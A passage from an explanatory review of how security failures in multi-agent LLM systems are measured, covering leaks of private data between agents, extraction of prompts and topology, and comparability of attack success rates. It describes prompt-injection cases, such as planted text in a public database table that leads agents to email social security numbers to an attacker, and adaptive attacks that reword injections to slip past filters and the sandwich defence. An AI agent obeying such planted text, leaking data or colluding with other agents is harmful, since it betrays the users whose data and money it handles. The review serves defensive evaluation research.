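| Output, messages or memory, two agents | 68.9 |

Adding the second agent therefore reduced leaks in the final answer but increased them across the system as a whole. The reduction may instead have come from giving the coordinator a more structured version of the task, which El Yagoubi and colleagues did not test separately.

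The paper's best-known figure is that checking only the final output misses 41.7% of violations. The figure is really a share of all runs. In 2,076 of the 4,979 runs, the output was clean but the messages or the memory leaked. It equals the rate for any leak minus the rate for outputs:

$$68.9\% - 27.2\% = 41.7\%$$

It is also close to the 41.6-point gap between messages and outputs, because almost every run that leaked in its output also leaked in its messages. The missed runs make up about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. For an auditor, it may matter more that 57% of the runs whose output passed the check had leaked internally. Nobody can calculate the share of individual violations from these data, because the software recorded only whether each channel leaked, not how many fields.

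Leak rates differed widely between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked private information in 28.1% of messages and 3.3% of outputs from its runs, while Mistral Large leaked it in 96.2% of messages and 47.5% of outputs. All five models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but every model leaked more in messages than in outputs.

El Yagoubi and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the detector misses some leaks. But it also raises false alarms, which matter more where leaks are rarer. If the test set's error rates apply to every channel, the true rate would be about 72% for messages and 25% for outputs, so the published figure for outputs would be slightly too high. A bigger doubt is that the paper defines internal leaks inconsistently. Its formula exempts fields that the task needs, but a table of definitions treats all vault data as unauthorised for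 internal sharing. If the detector followed the table, some of the 68.8% were messages that the task required.

Filters on the final output did not reduce leaks in the messages between agents. In a smaller test without attacks, one filter cut leaks in outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prototype that also masked messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

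### Distance from the secret

AgentLeak's two agents have only one link between them. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, tested larger groups with an experiment called MAMA. They gave one agent a document with personal details, such as an adoption certificate, and made another agent the attacker. All the agents worked on a harmless question about the same subject for up to ten rounds, while the attacker presented its requests as part of the task. The model often refused when its instructions told it openly to steal data. The leak rate is the share of personal details that the attacker's last message contained or that a model judge could infer from it.

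The groups had four to six agents, arranged in six topologies. The next table shows how the leak rate fell with distance in a chain of six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B. The averages come from Liu and colleagues' results for each pair of positions.

| Steps between attacker and target | Average leak rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.3 |

In a complete graph, where every agent is one step from every other, the rate was 25.3%, almost the same as for neighbours in the chain. So for this model, most of the difference between the two designs comes from the distance between the attacker and the target.

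This affects how to rank the topologies. Liu and colleagues average over types of position, so in a star they give equal weight to an attacker in the centre, a target in the centre, and two agents on the outside. In a star of six, however, two thirds of all possible pairs are on the outside. Weighting by the number of pairs gives the rates for an attacker and a target in random positions:

| Topology, six agents | Published average (%) | Weighted by pairs (%) |
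|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Star with an outer ring | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| Star | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Circle | 17.0 | 19.2 |
| Chain | 13.0 | 13.0 |

After reweighting, the star and the circle swap ranks. The tree's published average was 15.1%, but it can't be reweighted in the same way because the team tested only a third of the tree's pairs.

The pattern is weaker with other models. With GPT-4o, no topology of six agents leaked more than 4.5%. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked the most (5.3%), followed by the complete graph (4.3%), and repeated runs varied by up to three percentage points. The dataset is also small, with 25 questions and 104 personal details. Dates and places leaked far more often than names or official identity numbers, which suggests that the models withheld some kinds of detail more reliably than others.

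### Leaks without an attacker

Ogundoyin and Ikram studied how far secrets spread when every agent is honest. They ran each of 485 AgentLeak scenarios in six arrangements, three of which had no central agent. They mainly measured the share of scenarios in which a protected value reached an agent outside the original pair.

| Arrangement | Value reached an added agent (%) |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0 |
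| Star of seven | 34.4–38.6 |
| Fully connected group of four, seven or ten | 43.1–47.8 |
| Two-level hierarchy of seven | 49.9–52.2 |

The ranges cover runs with no attacker and with two levels of attacker, and the attacker made little difference. The share of scenarios with a leak in any channel also varied little, from 60.6% to 62.8%. Ogundoyin and Ikram conclude that topology mainly changes who receives a secret and has little effect on whether an agent reveals it.

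The rate for the original pair is zero by definition, since it has no added agents. The other rates also depend on the researchers' decision to add agents without updating the policy, which makes every added agent count as unauthorised. A bank that adds a fraud checker would presumably let it see some payments, and messages showing it those payments would not be leaks.

One set of figures doesn't fit the paper's definitions. A value went to some unauthorised recipient in 84.3% to 86.0% of scenarios, but at most 62.8% had an unauthorised disclosure in any channel. Under those definitions, every scenario in the first group should also be in the second.

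The hierarchy had the highest leak rate here, although Liu and colleagues recommend hierarchies as protection. This is partly because MAMA's attacker occupies one position, whereas here a leak to any of the five added agents counts. The results also depend on the software, LangGraph, which keeps a shared state that later agents can read. When the team repeated the hierarchy test in AutoGen, where agents pass messages along, the rate fell from 49.9% to 24.7%. Distance protects a secret only if agents have to repeat it to one another. When the value had to go through at least one intermediate agent, it reached an added agent in only 2.8% of AutoGen runs, compared with 60.3% in LangGraph.

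The model made more difference than the arrangement. Across the five larger arrangements, the rate was 57–66% for GPT-5-mini, 35–50% for Qwen3-32B, 21–24% for Llama-3.3-70B and 9–12% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded structured details such as salaries or phone numbers, but in the hierarchy it forwarded criminal histories 63.6% of the time.

### Redaction that depends on the recipient

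The same team built RECONS, a filter that looks for protected values in each message and checks whether the recipient is allowed to have them. If the recipient is not, RECONS encrypts, replaces, rewrites or removes the values. The team tested it on 405 scenarios not used to develop it.

| Filter | Secrets that still reached the wrong recipient (%) | Permitted values that still reached the right one (%) |
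|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard tool for removing personal data | 35.5 | 34.7 |
| Remove everything the detector finds | 28.3 | 20.5 |
| RECONS | 29.3 | 94.1 |
| RECONS with a fixed list of permitted values | 29.8 | 100 |

RECONS stops nearly as many leaks as removing everything, and does much less damage to legitimate work. But the last row suggests that most of this advantage comes from simply having a list of permitted values. Also checking the recipient stopped about 190 more leaks out of roughly 34,600, and blocked 18 of the 303 permitted values. All 303 came from ten scenarios, so the comparison is fragile. The paper also reports that without any filter, 0% of permitted values reached the right recipient, although 100% would be expected.

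The detector had missed the value in 95.5% of the remaining leaks. Notes and opinions were the hardest to catch, and 55.7% of them still leaked, compared with 17.6% of names and addresses. Systems such as FIDES, which label data and track the labels, are designed to avoid having to recognise the secret in the text.

### Harmless pieces that reveal a secret together

All of these filters inspect one value at a time. A person can also learn a secret by combining answers that are each permitted. Suppose three of the bank's agents answer one question each:

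1. Customer 4417 is Mr Hale.
2. Customer 4417 pays £60 a month to account 9920.
3. Account 9920 belongs to a debt advice service.

Together, the answers reveal that Mr Hale is getting help with debt. None of the three agents had this information, and no message contains it, so a search for the secret would find nothing. The inference fails if any one agent refuses to answer.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, define such leaks formally. If $S^A$ is everything the attacker has learned from the agents and already knew, the secret is

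$$s^{*} = g(S^A)$$

where $g$ is the way the attacker combines the pieces. A leak occurs if the attacker works out $s^{*}$ although no agent's data contain it. The team wrote 119 scenarios, with both sensitive and harmless combinations, and gave the attacker a correct plan of what to ask. The results therefore show what happens after an attacker has worked out which pieces to collect.

When agents only reasoned step by step before answering, the attacker succeeded in more than 60% of sensitive cases. Agents that also tried to guess what the questioner was after blocked 89–97% of sensitive requests, but their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. In a third design, the agents pooled their records of past questions and refused a request if any one of them objected. They blocked 86–90% of sensitive requests and succeeded on 66–70% of harmless tasks.

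Some of that loss is hard to avoid. If three agents each independently refuse 10% of harmless questions by mistake, a task that needs all three answers succeeds only about 73% of the time ($0.9^3$).

Ogundoyin and Ikram also looked for secrets that an observer could piece together, and after checking by hand they confirmed none in 179,098 cases. This is compatible with the finding of Patil and colleagues, who deliberately split every secret among the agents, because AgentLeak's scenarios give agents the sensitive values whole. How often real systems split secrets among agents is an open question.

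### Prompts, tools and the design itself

The leaked information can also belong to the company that built the system. The system's agent profiles, tools and topology may have taken months to develop, and a competitor could copy them. *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MASLeak, an attack that tries to extract all of these and the number of agents. The attacker is an ordinary user who knows only the system's purpose and sees only its final answers.

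To extract an agent's instructions, the attacker's request has to reach that agent, the agent has to give the instructions away, and they have to survive in the answer:

$$P_{\text{extract}} = P_{\text{propagate}} \times P_{\text{leak}} \times P_{\text{retain}}$$

If the probabilities are 90%, 80% and 70%, the attack succeeds about half the time. A single-agent test measures only the second probability.

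Wang and colleagues tried the attack on 810 artificial applications and scored each type of protected information differently. With GPT-4o, the extracted system prompts had an average similarity of 0.853 to the real ones, and 72.4% contained the real prompt word for word. Agents revealed their tools correctly in 56.7% of cases. The reconstructed topologies scored 0.904 out of 1, which measures how close they were to the real ones, not how many were exactly right.

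Measuring leaks by similarity rather than exact copying can change the conclusion. For software applications with a complete graph, prompts extracted from Qwen-2.5-72B had an average similarity of 0.909, but only 34.7% contained the full original. A paraphrase may be enough for someone who wants to imitate the product, but someone looking for a password in the prompt needs the exact text. The headline "attack success rate" of 87% for prompts and instructions seems to be GPT-4o's average similarity score, since its two scores, 0.853 and 0.890, average 0.87.

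Several papers from 2026 deal only with protecting or attacking the topology. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) notes that the topology has commercial value and that an attacker can use it to identify the most important agents. The interception study of ChatDev described earlier illustrates how this helps an attacker, since attacks on the programmer worked far more often than attacks on a randomly chosen agent.

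What the attacker can see differs between these papers. In *Concealing*, the attacker sees only final responses, but may try to make the system include other agents' work in them. The attacker in *Illusion* (2026) already has the messages between agents, in order, and has to work out which agent wrote to which. *WebWeaver* (2026) also uses agents' conversations, without asking for the agents' names, and trains on conversations from a system that the attacker runs. A defence that keeps messages out of the final answer would hinder the attacker in *Concealing*, but not one who already has the messages.

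### Data behind an orchestrator

Ordinary access control can fail to keep data private even when it works as designed. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a personnel system in which an orchestrator directs one agent that queries a database and another that sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one with social security numbers. The database agent can read the private table only when the user has permission.

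The attacker has no permission to see the private numbers but can put text into the public table. When an authorised employee later asks an ordinary question, the database agent reads the planted text and fetches the private numbers. It then gets the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker. The access check approves the query because the employee is allowed to see the numbers, and the leak happens after that check.

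Naik and colleagues made 3,000 attempts on each of five models, using ten attacks with and without knowledge of the database's structure. At least one attack worked on each model except Claude Sonnet 4, where all 3,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, that would suggest these attacks succeed against Claude Sonnet 4 less than about 0.1% of the time.

An attempt counts as successful only if the exact data arrive at the attacker's address. If the system emails the numbers to a different stranger, the attempt counts as a failure, even though the employees' privacy has suffered. AgentLeak would count the same run as a leak as soon as the database agent put the numbers in a message.

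Naik and colleagues also report the expected number of questions before an attack works, which is the number of attempts divided by the number of successes. The planted text stays in the table, so even an attack that works once in 100 questions has repeated chances to succeed. After 100 questions that touch that text, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

### Benchmarks with no attacker

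Two other benchmarks have no attacker trying to steal information. *MAGPIE* (2025) has 200 negotiations, over matters such as university admissions and dividing resources, in which each agent holds private information relevant to the outcome. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite leakage of up to 56% in MAGPIE, even when agents had instructions not to disclose. But every negotiation has a solution once the agents know each other's secrets, so withholding them can prevent a deal. *PiSAs* adds that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each secret without assessing who may receive it.

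*CalBench* (2026) tests seven models on arranging meetings between people with private calendars. An agent has to say that three o'clock doesn't work, but it doesn't have to reveal that the reason is a hospital appointment. A conventional program computes the possible solutions, so the test can measure both how well the agents coordinate and how much they reveal.

Results like these give a baseline for attacks. A malicious member that behaves normally should learn about as much as an honest one, so an attack has an effect only if it obtains more than that. In AgentLeak, messages leaked private information in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper also reports an attack success rate of 79.9%, but it counts any attacked run with a leak in any channel as a success, so most of those leaks might have happened without the attack.

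A baseline doesn't show how much a determined attacker could get. In the scripted conversations that Ogundoyin and Ikram studied, agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns in which another agent asked them to confirm a specific guess, and in at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. An attacker can ask for such confirmation in every message, though honest agents may seldom ask for it.

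## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Two attack success rates can be compared if they count the same event in the same unit, under the same threat model, and with equally accurate scoring. Published rates seldom meet all these conditions, and even a single experiment can produce several rates.

Suppose researchers run a chain of five agents 100 times, with an instruction planted in the text that the first agent reads. The first agent obeys the instruction and passes it on in 60 runs. The second agent obeys in 30 of those runs, and the third, the only one with a payment tool, obeys in 12. The fourth and fifth agents never obey.

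| What the rate counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: runs in which the first agent obeyed | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Harm per run: runs in which the agent with the tool obeyed | 12 of 100 | 12% |
| Harm given entry | 12 of 60 | 20% |
| Agent-runs: each agent counted once in each run | 102 of 500 | 20.4% |

All four are valid attack success rates, and the last two are close only by coincidence. Adding five idle agents to the end of the chain would lower the agent-run rate to 10.2% without changing the other rates or making the money any safer.

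A bank mainly needs the harm per run, which is how often a payment goes wrong. An engineer who wants to improve the system also needs the rates at the earlier stages. A harm rate of 12% could also come from a chain in which the first three agents all obeyed in the same 12 runs. In that chain, the first agent stops most attacks and the later ones stop none.

The success rate also depends on which runs are in the denominator. If the planted text reached the first agent in only 80 of the 100 runs, the harm rate is 12% of all runs but 15% of the runs in which an agent received the text. *HARP* (2026), a method for measuring how harm spreads beyond the attacked agents, uses only queries that contain the attack's trigger. This is a sensible way to test how agents respond to the trigger, but it doesn't measure how often a real attacker could get the trigger to them.

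### Attempts, judges and test cases

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, describes two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

One of their examples compares two jailbreaks of the model Llama 2 13B. The reported success rates were 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation got 392 answers to each request and chose the most promising one, while GCG got only one answer. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts will succeed 98% of the time. The gap is therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

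Repeated attempts can make a jailbreak look unnecessary. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 requests without a jailbreak and sampled 50 answers to each, with the randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks, which used a different judge, reported a success rate of 88% for the best one on the same model.

The same arithmetic applies to a group of agents. In the five-agent chain, an attacker who gets ten independent tries succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. Two teams could therefore report 12% and 72% for the same attack on the same system, if one measures success per try and the other measures success within ten tries.

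The judge can also create a difference where none exists. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the reported rate is:

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose half the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes ($t = 0.76$, $f = 0.16$), so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30% ($t = 0.90$, $f = 0.30$), so the reported rate is 60%. The rates differ because most of the judge's mistakes on the first system are missed successes, while most on the second are failed attacks counted as successes.

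This is a particular risk when researchers compare one agent with a group, because the last agent in a group often repackages the others' work. Researchers have to check the judge against people separately for each system, since a mixed sample would not reveal the problem.

The test cases may be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten "harmful" requests about political activities that an earlier study had used to measure violations of OpenAI's policy. They found that answering would clearly violate the policy in one case, might in seven, and clearly would not in two. A model that answered those two would not have violated the policy, but the study would have counted two successful attacks.

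### What published evaluations report

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Thirteen compute an attack success rate, but they use different units and define success differently, so a rate of 60% may mean something quite different from one work to another.

The works also often omit facts about the system. The topology is available for 38 of the 44 and the model for 32, but only 18 give an exact number of agents. Without that number, readers cannot convert a rate per agent into a rate per run. The count of 18 may be slightly low, because the audit's table seems to omit the agent counts that ACIArena's appendix gives for each system.

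Two of the works let agents create new agents, all under a single administrator, and the rest keep the membership fixed. A low success rate in these tests is therefore weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against a bank whose assistant deals with unfamiliar agents from other companies.

Researchers often record enough detail to calculate a rate for each stage. Twenty works examine full records of the runs, and another 20 examine individual agents' messages or actions. But only one of the 20 with full records maps which events depended on which. A record can show that the planner read a doctored bill and that the executor later paid the wrong account, but the payment might have had another cause. To check, Yang and colleagues recommend replaying the run without the suspected step.

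Measures with the same name can have different meanings. *MADBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that debate an answer, has an "amplification factor" that can be calculated for success rates or for cost. For success rates, it is the debate's rate divided by a single agent's. This ratio is hard to compare across attacks because its maximum depends on the single agent's rate. If an attack works on the single agent half the time, the factor cannot exceed 2, but if it works 5% of the time, the factor can reach 20. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 20% to 60% both give a factor of 3, although the second adds far more successful attacks.

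### Did it matter that there were several agents?

A high success rate in a group of agents does not show that the group made the attack easier. Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction between agents can play in a security failure. The examples in the table apply these roles to the bank.

| Role of interaction | What it means | Example | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about as likely without the interaction | One assistant working alone pays the doctored bill as often as the planner and executor do | The same attack on a matching single agent |
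| Amplified | The failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it more likely, more widespread, longer-lasting or more harmful | The pair pays the doctored bill twice as often as one assistant does | The same attack on a matching single agent |
| Composition-induced | The failure appears only when agents or steps are combined | Three harmless answers together reveal that a customer is in debt | Each piece alone, no pieces, and all the pieces together |
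| Structural | The protected property is itself a relation between agents | Two payment checkers secretly agree how to vote | The same group with only that relation changed |

A single-agent test would make no sense for a structural failure, since one checker cannot collude with itself. The bank could instead keep all the checkers and block the channel that two of them use to coordinate. If their votes still match as often as before, the channel did not cause the agreement.

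The audit found 21 works that studied inherited or amplified failures, and only six of them compared the group with a single agent. The other 15 show that an attack works on a group, but not whether it would have worked as well on one agent. The audit also found 36 evaluations that needed a comparison that varied the relation between agents, and 12 had one. A work can appear in both counts. The study of harmful requests by Hagag and colleagues, described earlier, includes the kind of comparison that is usually missing.

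Matching a single agent to a group is difficult in practice. Naik and colleagues tested an attack that emailed private personnel data to an outsider, then repeated it with agents added and removed. One version added two agents, for writing reports and scheduling meetings, another kept only the orchestrator and the database agent, and a third kept only the database agent. The two smaller versions had no agent that could send email, so the researchers changed the attacker's goal to copying the private data into a public table.

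GPT-4.1-mini was vulnerable in all four versions, but most models were safe in some and vulnerable in others, with no consistent pattern. Naik and colleagues conclude that a model's safety in a single-agent test does not indicate its safety in a group, or vice versa. This is useful to a company choosing a model, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. Claude Sonnet 4 never emailed the data but was more vulnerable when the goal was to copy it to the public table, so some of the differences between versions may come from the change of goal. Giving every version the copying goal would have ruled this out.

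### Six systems under the same attacks

An and colleagues built ACIArena to test different systems in the same way. Each of its 1,356 cases pairs an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its profile or the messages between agents, and their objectives are hijacking, disruption or exfiltration. The tasks cover mathematics, programming, science and medicine. The researchers kept only complex tasks that divide naturally into parts, because one uncompromised agent could solve a simple task alone and hide the effect of a compromised agent.

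The six systems have two to six agents each, and only one agent is malicious in each test. The models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, all several generations old, so the rates are more useful for comparing designs than for judging current risk. The next table gives the programming results for GPT-4o-mini, in per cent. Benign utility is the share of tasks that the system solved when it was not under attack.

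| System | Agents | Benign utility | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Exfiltration succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 4 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 59.1 | 26.0 |
| AutoGen | 2 | 51.1 | 80.8 | 90.9 | 77.6 |
| AgentVerse | 4 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 45.8 | 80.5 |
| MetaGPT | 5 | 51.1 | 100.0 | 88.9 | 80.2 |
| Self Consistency | 6 | 52.8 | 95.0 | 76.9 | 80.0 |
| LLM Debate | 4 | 54.4 | 100.0 | 86.7 | 80.2 |

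CAMEL seems the safest against hijacking and exfiltration, but it also solved far fewer tasks than the other systems. On medical questions, no hijacking attempt succeeded against it, but it solved only 7.3% of the questions without an attack. Random guessing would get about 25% of these four-option multiple-choice questions right, so CAMEL probably often failed to produce a usable answer at all. An and colleagues attribute its apparent robustness to this poor performance, since a system that can't complete its own tasks may be equally bad at completing the attacker's.

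They also see an inherent trade-off between robustness and utility. Their programming results support this less clearly. AgentVerse had the highest benign utility of the six systems and the second-lowest rate of hijacking. The five systems other than CAMEL differ by less than seven points in utility but by more than 50 in hijacking, so utility cannot explain most of the difference in hijacking. A better test would measure how often the attack succeeds on tasks that a system solves when nobody attacks it.

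The scoring also differs between columns. A model judge scored the 585 disruption cases, and a search for a fixed string scored the other 771. In one hijacking case, the attack counts as a success if a certain web address appears in the final response, even if it appears in a warning to the user. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of 50 sampled tasks, but the researchers drew the sample from tasks they had excluded from the benchmark, which may have been easier to judge.

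Topology alone did not predict robustness. An and colleagues repeated CORBA, the attack in which blocked agents block others, on the same topologies with three sets of agent profiles, which described a fact-checker, a mathematician and a software architect. An attack that succeeded almost every time with one profile could be largely ineffective with another, and the ranking of the topologies also changed. If a study tests five topologies with one set of profiles, its results may therefore hold only for those profiles.

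The same caution applies to defences. The "sandwich" defence repeats the user's task after the untrusted text to keep the agent on that task. The table shows its effect on programming tasks, in per cent. The undefended rates differ from those above, presumably because the team used another model for this test.

| System | Hijacking, undefended | Hijacking, sandwich | Exfiltration, undefended | Exfiltration, sandwich |
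|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 92.8 | 79.7 | 54.0 | 60.0 |
| AgentVerse | 50.3 | 32.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 |
| MetaGPT | 79.4 | 10.0 | 60.4 | 71.6 |

Hijacking became less common in all three systems, but exfiltration became more common in two of them. An and colleagues suggest that exfiltration attacks make the theft look like part of the real task, for instance by presenting a secret key as part of the requested program, so a reminder of the task also reinforces the theft. They did not test this explanation separately. A single average over the objectives would hide this difference.

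### Testing the propagation index

ACIArena's propagation index is meant to measure spread by giving more weight to malicious agents further from the final response. The weights always add up to one, which causes a problem, as a small example shows.

Suppose the malicious agent can be one, two or three steps from the final response, and the attack succeeds half the time from each position, so the index is 50%. In another system, all three agents send their work straight to the final response, and the attack again succeeds half the time. The index is still 50% because the distances cancel out when the success rates are equal, even though the attack in the first system had to persist through as many as three steps.

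Two opposite patterns can also produce the same index. In these invented figures, the distant agent is two steps from the response and the near agent is one step away.

| System | Success from the distant agent | Success from the near agent | Index | Plain average | Index divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 30% | 50% | 45% | 1.11 |
| Y | 40% | 70% | 50% | 55% | 0.91 |

X and Y have the same index, although attacks succeed more often from further away in X and less often in Y. The index mostly reflects the overall success rate. Dividing it by the plain average would remove that effect. The result would be above 1 if distant agents are more dangerous, below 1 if near agents are, and 1 if distance makes no difference. Reporting the success rate for each distance, as Liu and colleagues did for leaked secrets, would be even clearer.

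The definition also does not specify how to treat the agent that writes the final response. If that agent's distance is zero, its weight is zero, and the index excludes what could be the most dangerous position. In two of the six systems, LLM Debate and Self Consistency, a compromised aggregator did the most harm of any agent under all three objectives when GPT-4o solved mathematics tasks.

### Attackers who adapt

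These rates also depend on how hard the attacker tries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team adapted an attack to each defence by proposing a text, scoring the outcome, keeping the best attempts and revising them. An algorithm, a trained model or people did the revising, depending on the defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

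The sandwich defence was one of the 12, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks beat it as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted attack beat it more than 95% of the time. The adapted text presented the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task required, so the defence's repetition of the task did not help. ACIArena did not tune its attacks to the sandwich defence, so an adapted attack might hijack MetaGPT far more often than the 10% reported with that defence.

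Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers may not be comparable across defences, because they kept each defence's original test. They also gave their attackers a lot of computing power, since the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. Ranking defences requires testing each one on the same tasks, against attackers with the same computing power.

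Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, provide such a test for single agents. A language model revises the planted text for six rounds and learns only how often each version worked. It does not know which defence is in place. These are the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, in per cent:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DRIFT | 2.6 | 6.4 |
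| ProtectAI | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | 12.6 | 33.4 |

PIGuard has the best result of the four against the fixed attack and the second worst against the adaptive one. PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter screen out text that looks like an injected instruction, but the optimiser can find wording that doesn't. DRIFT limits which tools the agent may call, which is harder to get around by rewording, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed by 18 points.

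A low attack success rate may also have nothing to do with the defence. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence, so any defence tested on that model would look nearly perfect. A defence therefore has to be compared with an undefended run of the same model, just as a group has to be compared with a single agent.

The mix of tasks also changes the rate. Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. A task is fully specified if, for example, the user asks the agent to change an address and gives the new one. A request to pay the bill in a file leaves the amount and the payee open, and a request to do everything on an online to-do list leaves even the action open. The adaptive attack succeeded against PIGuard in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those with an open action. With the same agent, defence and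 attack, a test with four fully specified tasks for every open-action task would give a rate of about 25%, and a test with the opposite mix would give about 47%.

Attackers also improve over time, and an attack success rate depends on which model attacks and how many attempts it gets. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used up to 16 cooperating agents to search for injections that would make a single target agent call an unrelated tool. The target, Gemini 4 Argon, ran without its external safety filters. Across 100 scenarios, weaker Gemini models had a success rate of 0% within 150 attempts. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the rate was 13% within 150 attempts and 34% within 320.

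Success rates also depend on whether the attacker may learn from one test case to the next. Against another target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded in 66 of 100 scenarios with a fixed list of strategies, and in 95 when it started with an empty list but could add whatever worked. In the second set-up, the scenarios are not independent, because a success in the tenth can help in the fiftieth. The usual margins of error assume independence, so they would be wrong.

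Results from adaptive attacks are hard to reproduce. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams do not publish their attackers, for fear of misuse, so others cannot run the same attack on a newer model. In their one comparison with an openly available attacker, which was small, their method succeeded six times out of 80 and the other twice. Fixed attacks are easy to repeat but rarely work on the latest models. AutoDojo's published code offers a compromise, although its results will still change with the optimising model.

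The same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks exists for groups of agents. Paul and Nandy tested their defence only with fixed texts and acknowledge that attackers who adapt may do better. An and colleagues adapted attacks to their own defence, ACI-Sentinel, which deletes anything in an agent's output that doesn't help answer the user's question. The hijacking rate rose from 6.7% to 36.7% in AutoGen, from 3.3% to 13.3% in AgentVerse and from zero to 10% in MetaGPT.

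The percentages are consistent with 30 cases per system, so AutoGen went from two successes to 11, while MetaGPT went from none to three. AutoGen's increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but MetaGPT's could be. A system with a true rate of 9.5% would produce no successes in 30 independent cases about 5% of the time.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no successful attacks supports a lower success rate over a higher one. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an attack succeeds in 1% of cases or only 0.5%. If the cases are independent, 138 without a success double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 raise them tenfold. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, even 520 cases without a success raise those odds by only about 30%.

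The attack with the highest success rate is not always the best one for comparing systems. As Kaur points out, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe systems does not help distinguish them. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones is much more useful, because a single failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by nine.

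### What a result should state

Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the name, as in "per-run attack success rate", and recording the model, the settings, the state of the environment and the version of the evaluator. Combined with the problems described above, this suggests that a reproducible result should state:

- the threat model, including what the attacker knows about the defence, how many attempts are allowed and whether the attacker can learn between cases;
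- the success event, the unit counted, and the raw numbers above and below the line;
- who or what judged success, with error rates for each system compared;
- the models and their versions, the number of agents, their roles, tools and memory, the topology, and whether agents can join;
- the results of the matching control, such as a single agent, an undefended system or the same group with one link removed;
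- benign utility on the same kinds of task;
- the number of runs, the randomness settings and the versions of the environment and the evaluator.

For a claim about spread, the result should also give a rate for each stage, as in the five-agent chain.

One objection to a fixed definition is that it can narrow what people test. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that most defences and benchmarks overlook tasks in which the agent is supposed to act on what it reads. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant to follow the payment instructions in her landlord's letter. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside text would have a very low attack success rate, but it would also stop the assistant from doing what she asked. Its benign utility would still look fine if none of the ordinary tasks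 tested were like hers.

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with five kinds of such tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined strong protection, high utility and speed. Many had looked effective on older benchmarks because they suppressed text that the agent needed. The older definitions were precise enough to give repeatable numbers, but defences could score well under them by suppressing this text.

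This is a good reason to revise definitions but not to leave them vague, since researchers using an undefined success rate would not have found the problem either. Researchers can also look for failures without measuring a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt such work from their criticism because one reproducible example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Benchmark developers can then add the new failure to the next version, but rates from the two versions will not be directly comparable.

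## Can these definitions be used to prove a system secure?

Researchers can prove some security properties, but only under stated assumptions. An experiment reports only the best attack that somebody found, not the maximum in the attack formula. If 949 attacks fail, the bank knows that those 949 attacks failed. A proof must also cover attacks that nobody has tried, so it needs a property that holds in every run the threat model permits. In the notation of the repaired formula:

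$$\tau_{\delta}(q,\omega) \in \mathcal{P} \quad \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta,\ \text{every } q \text{ and every } \omega$$

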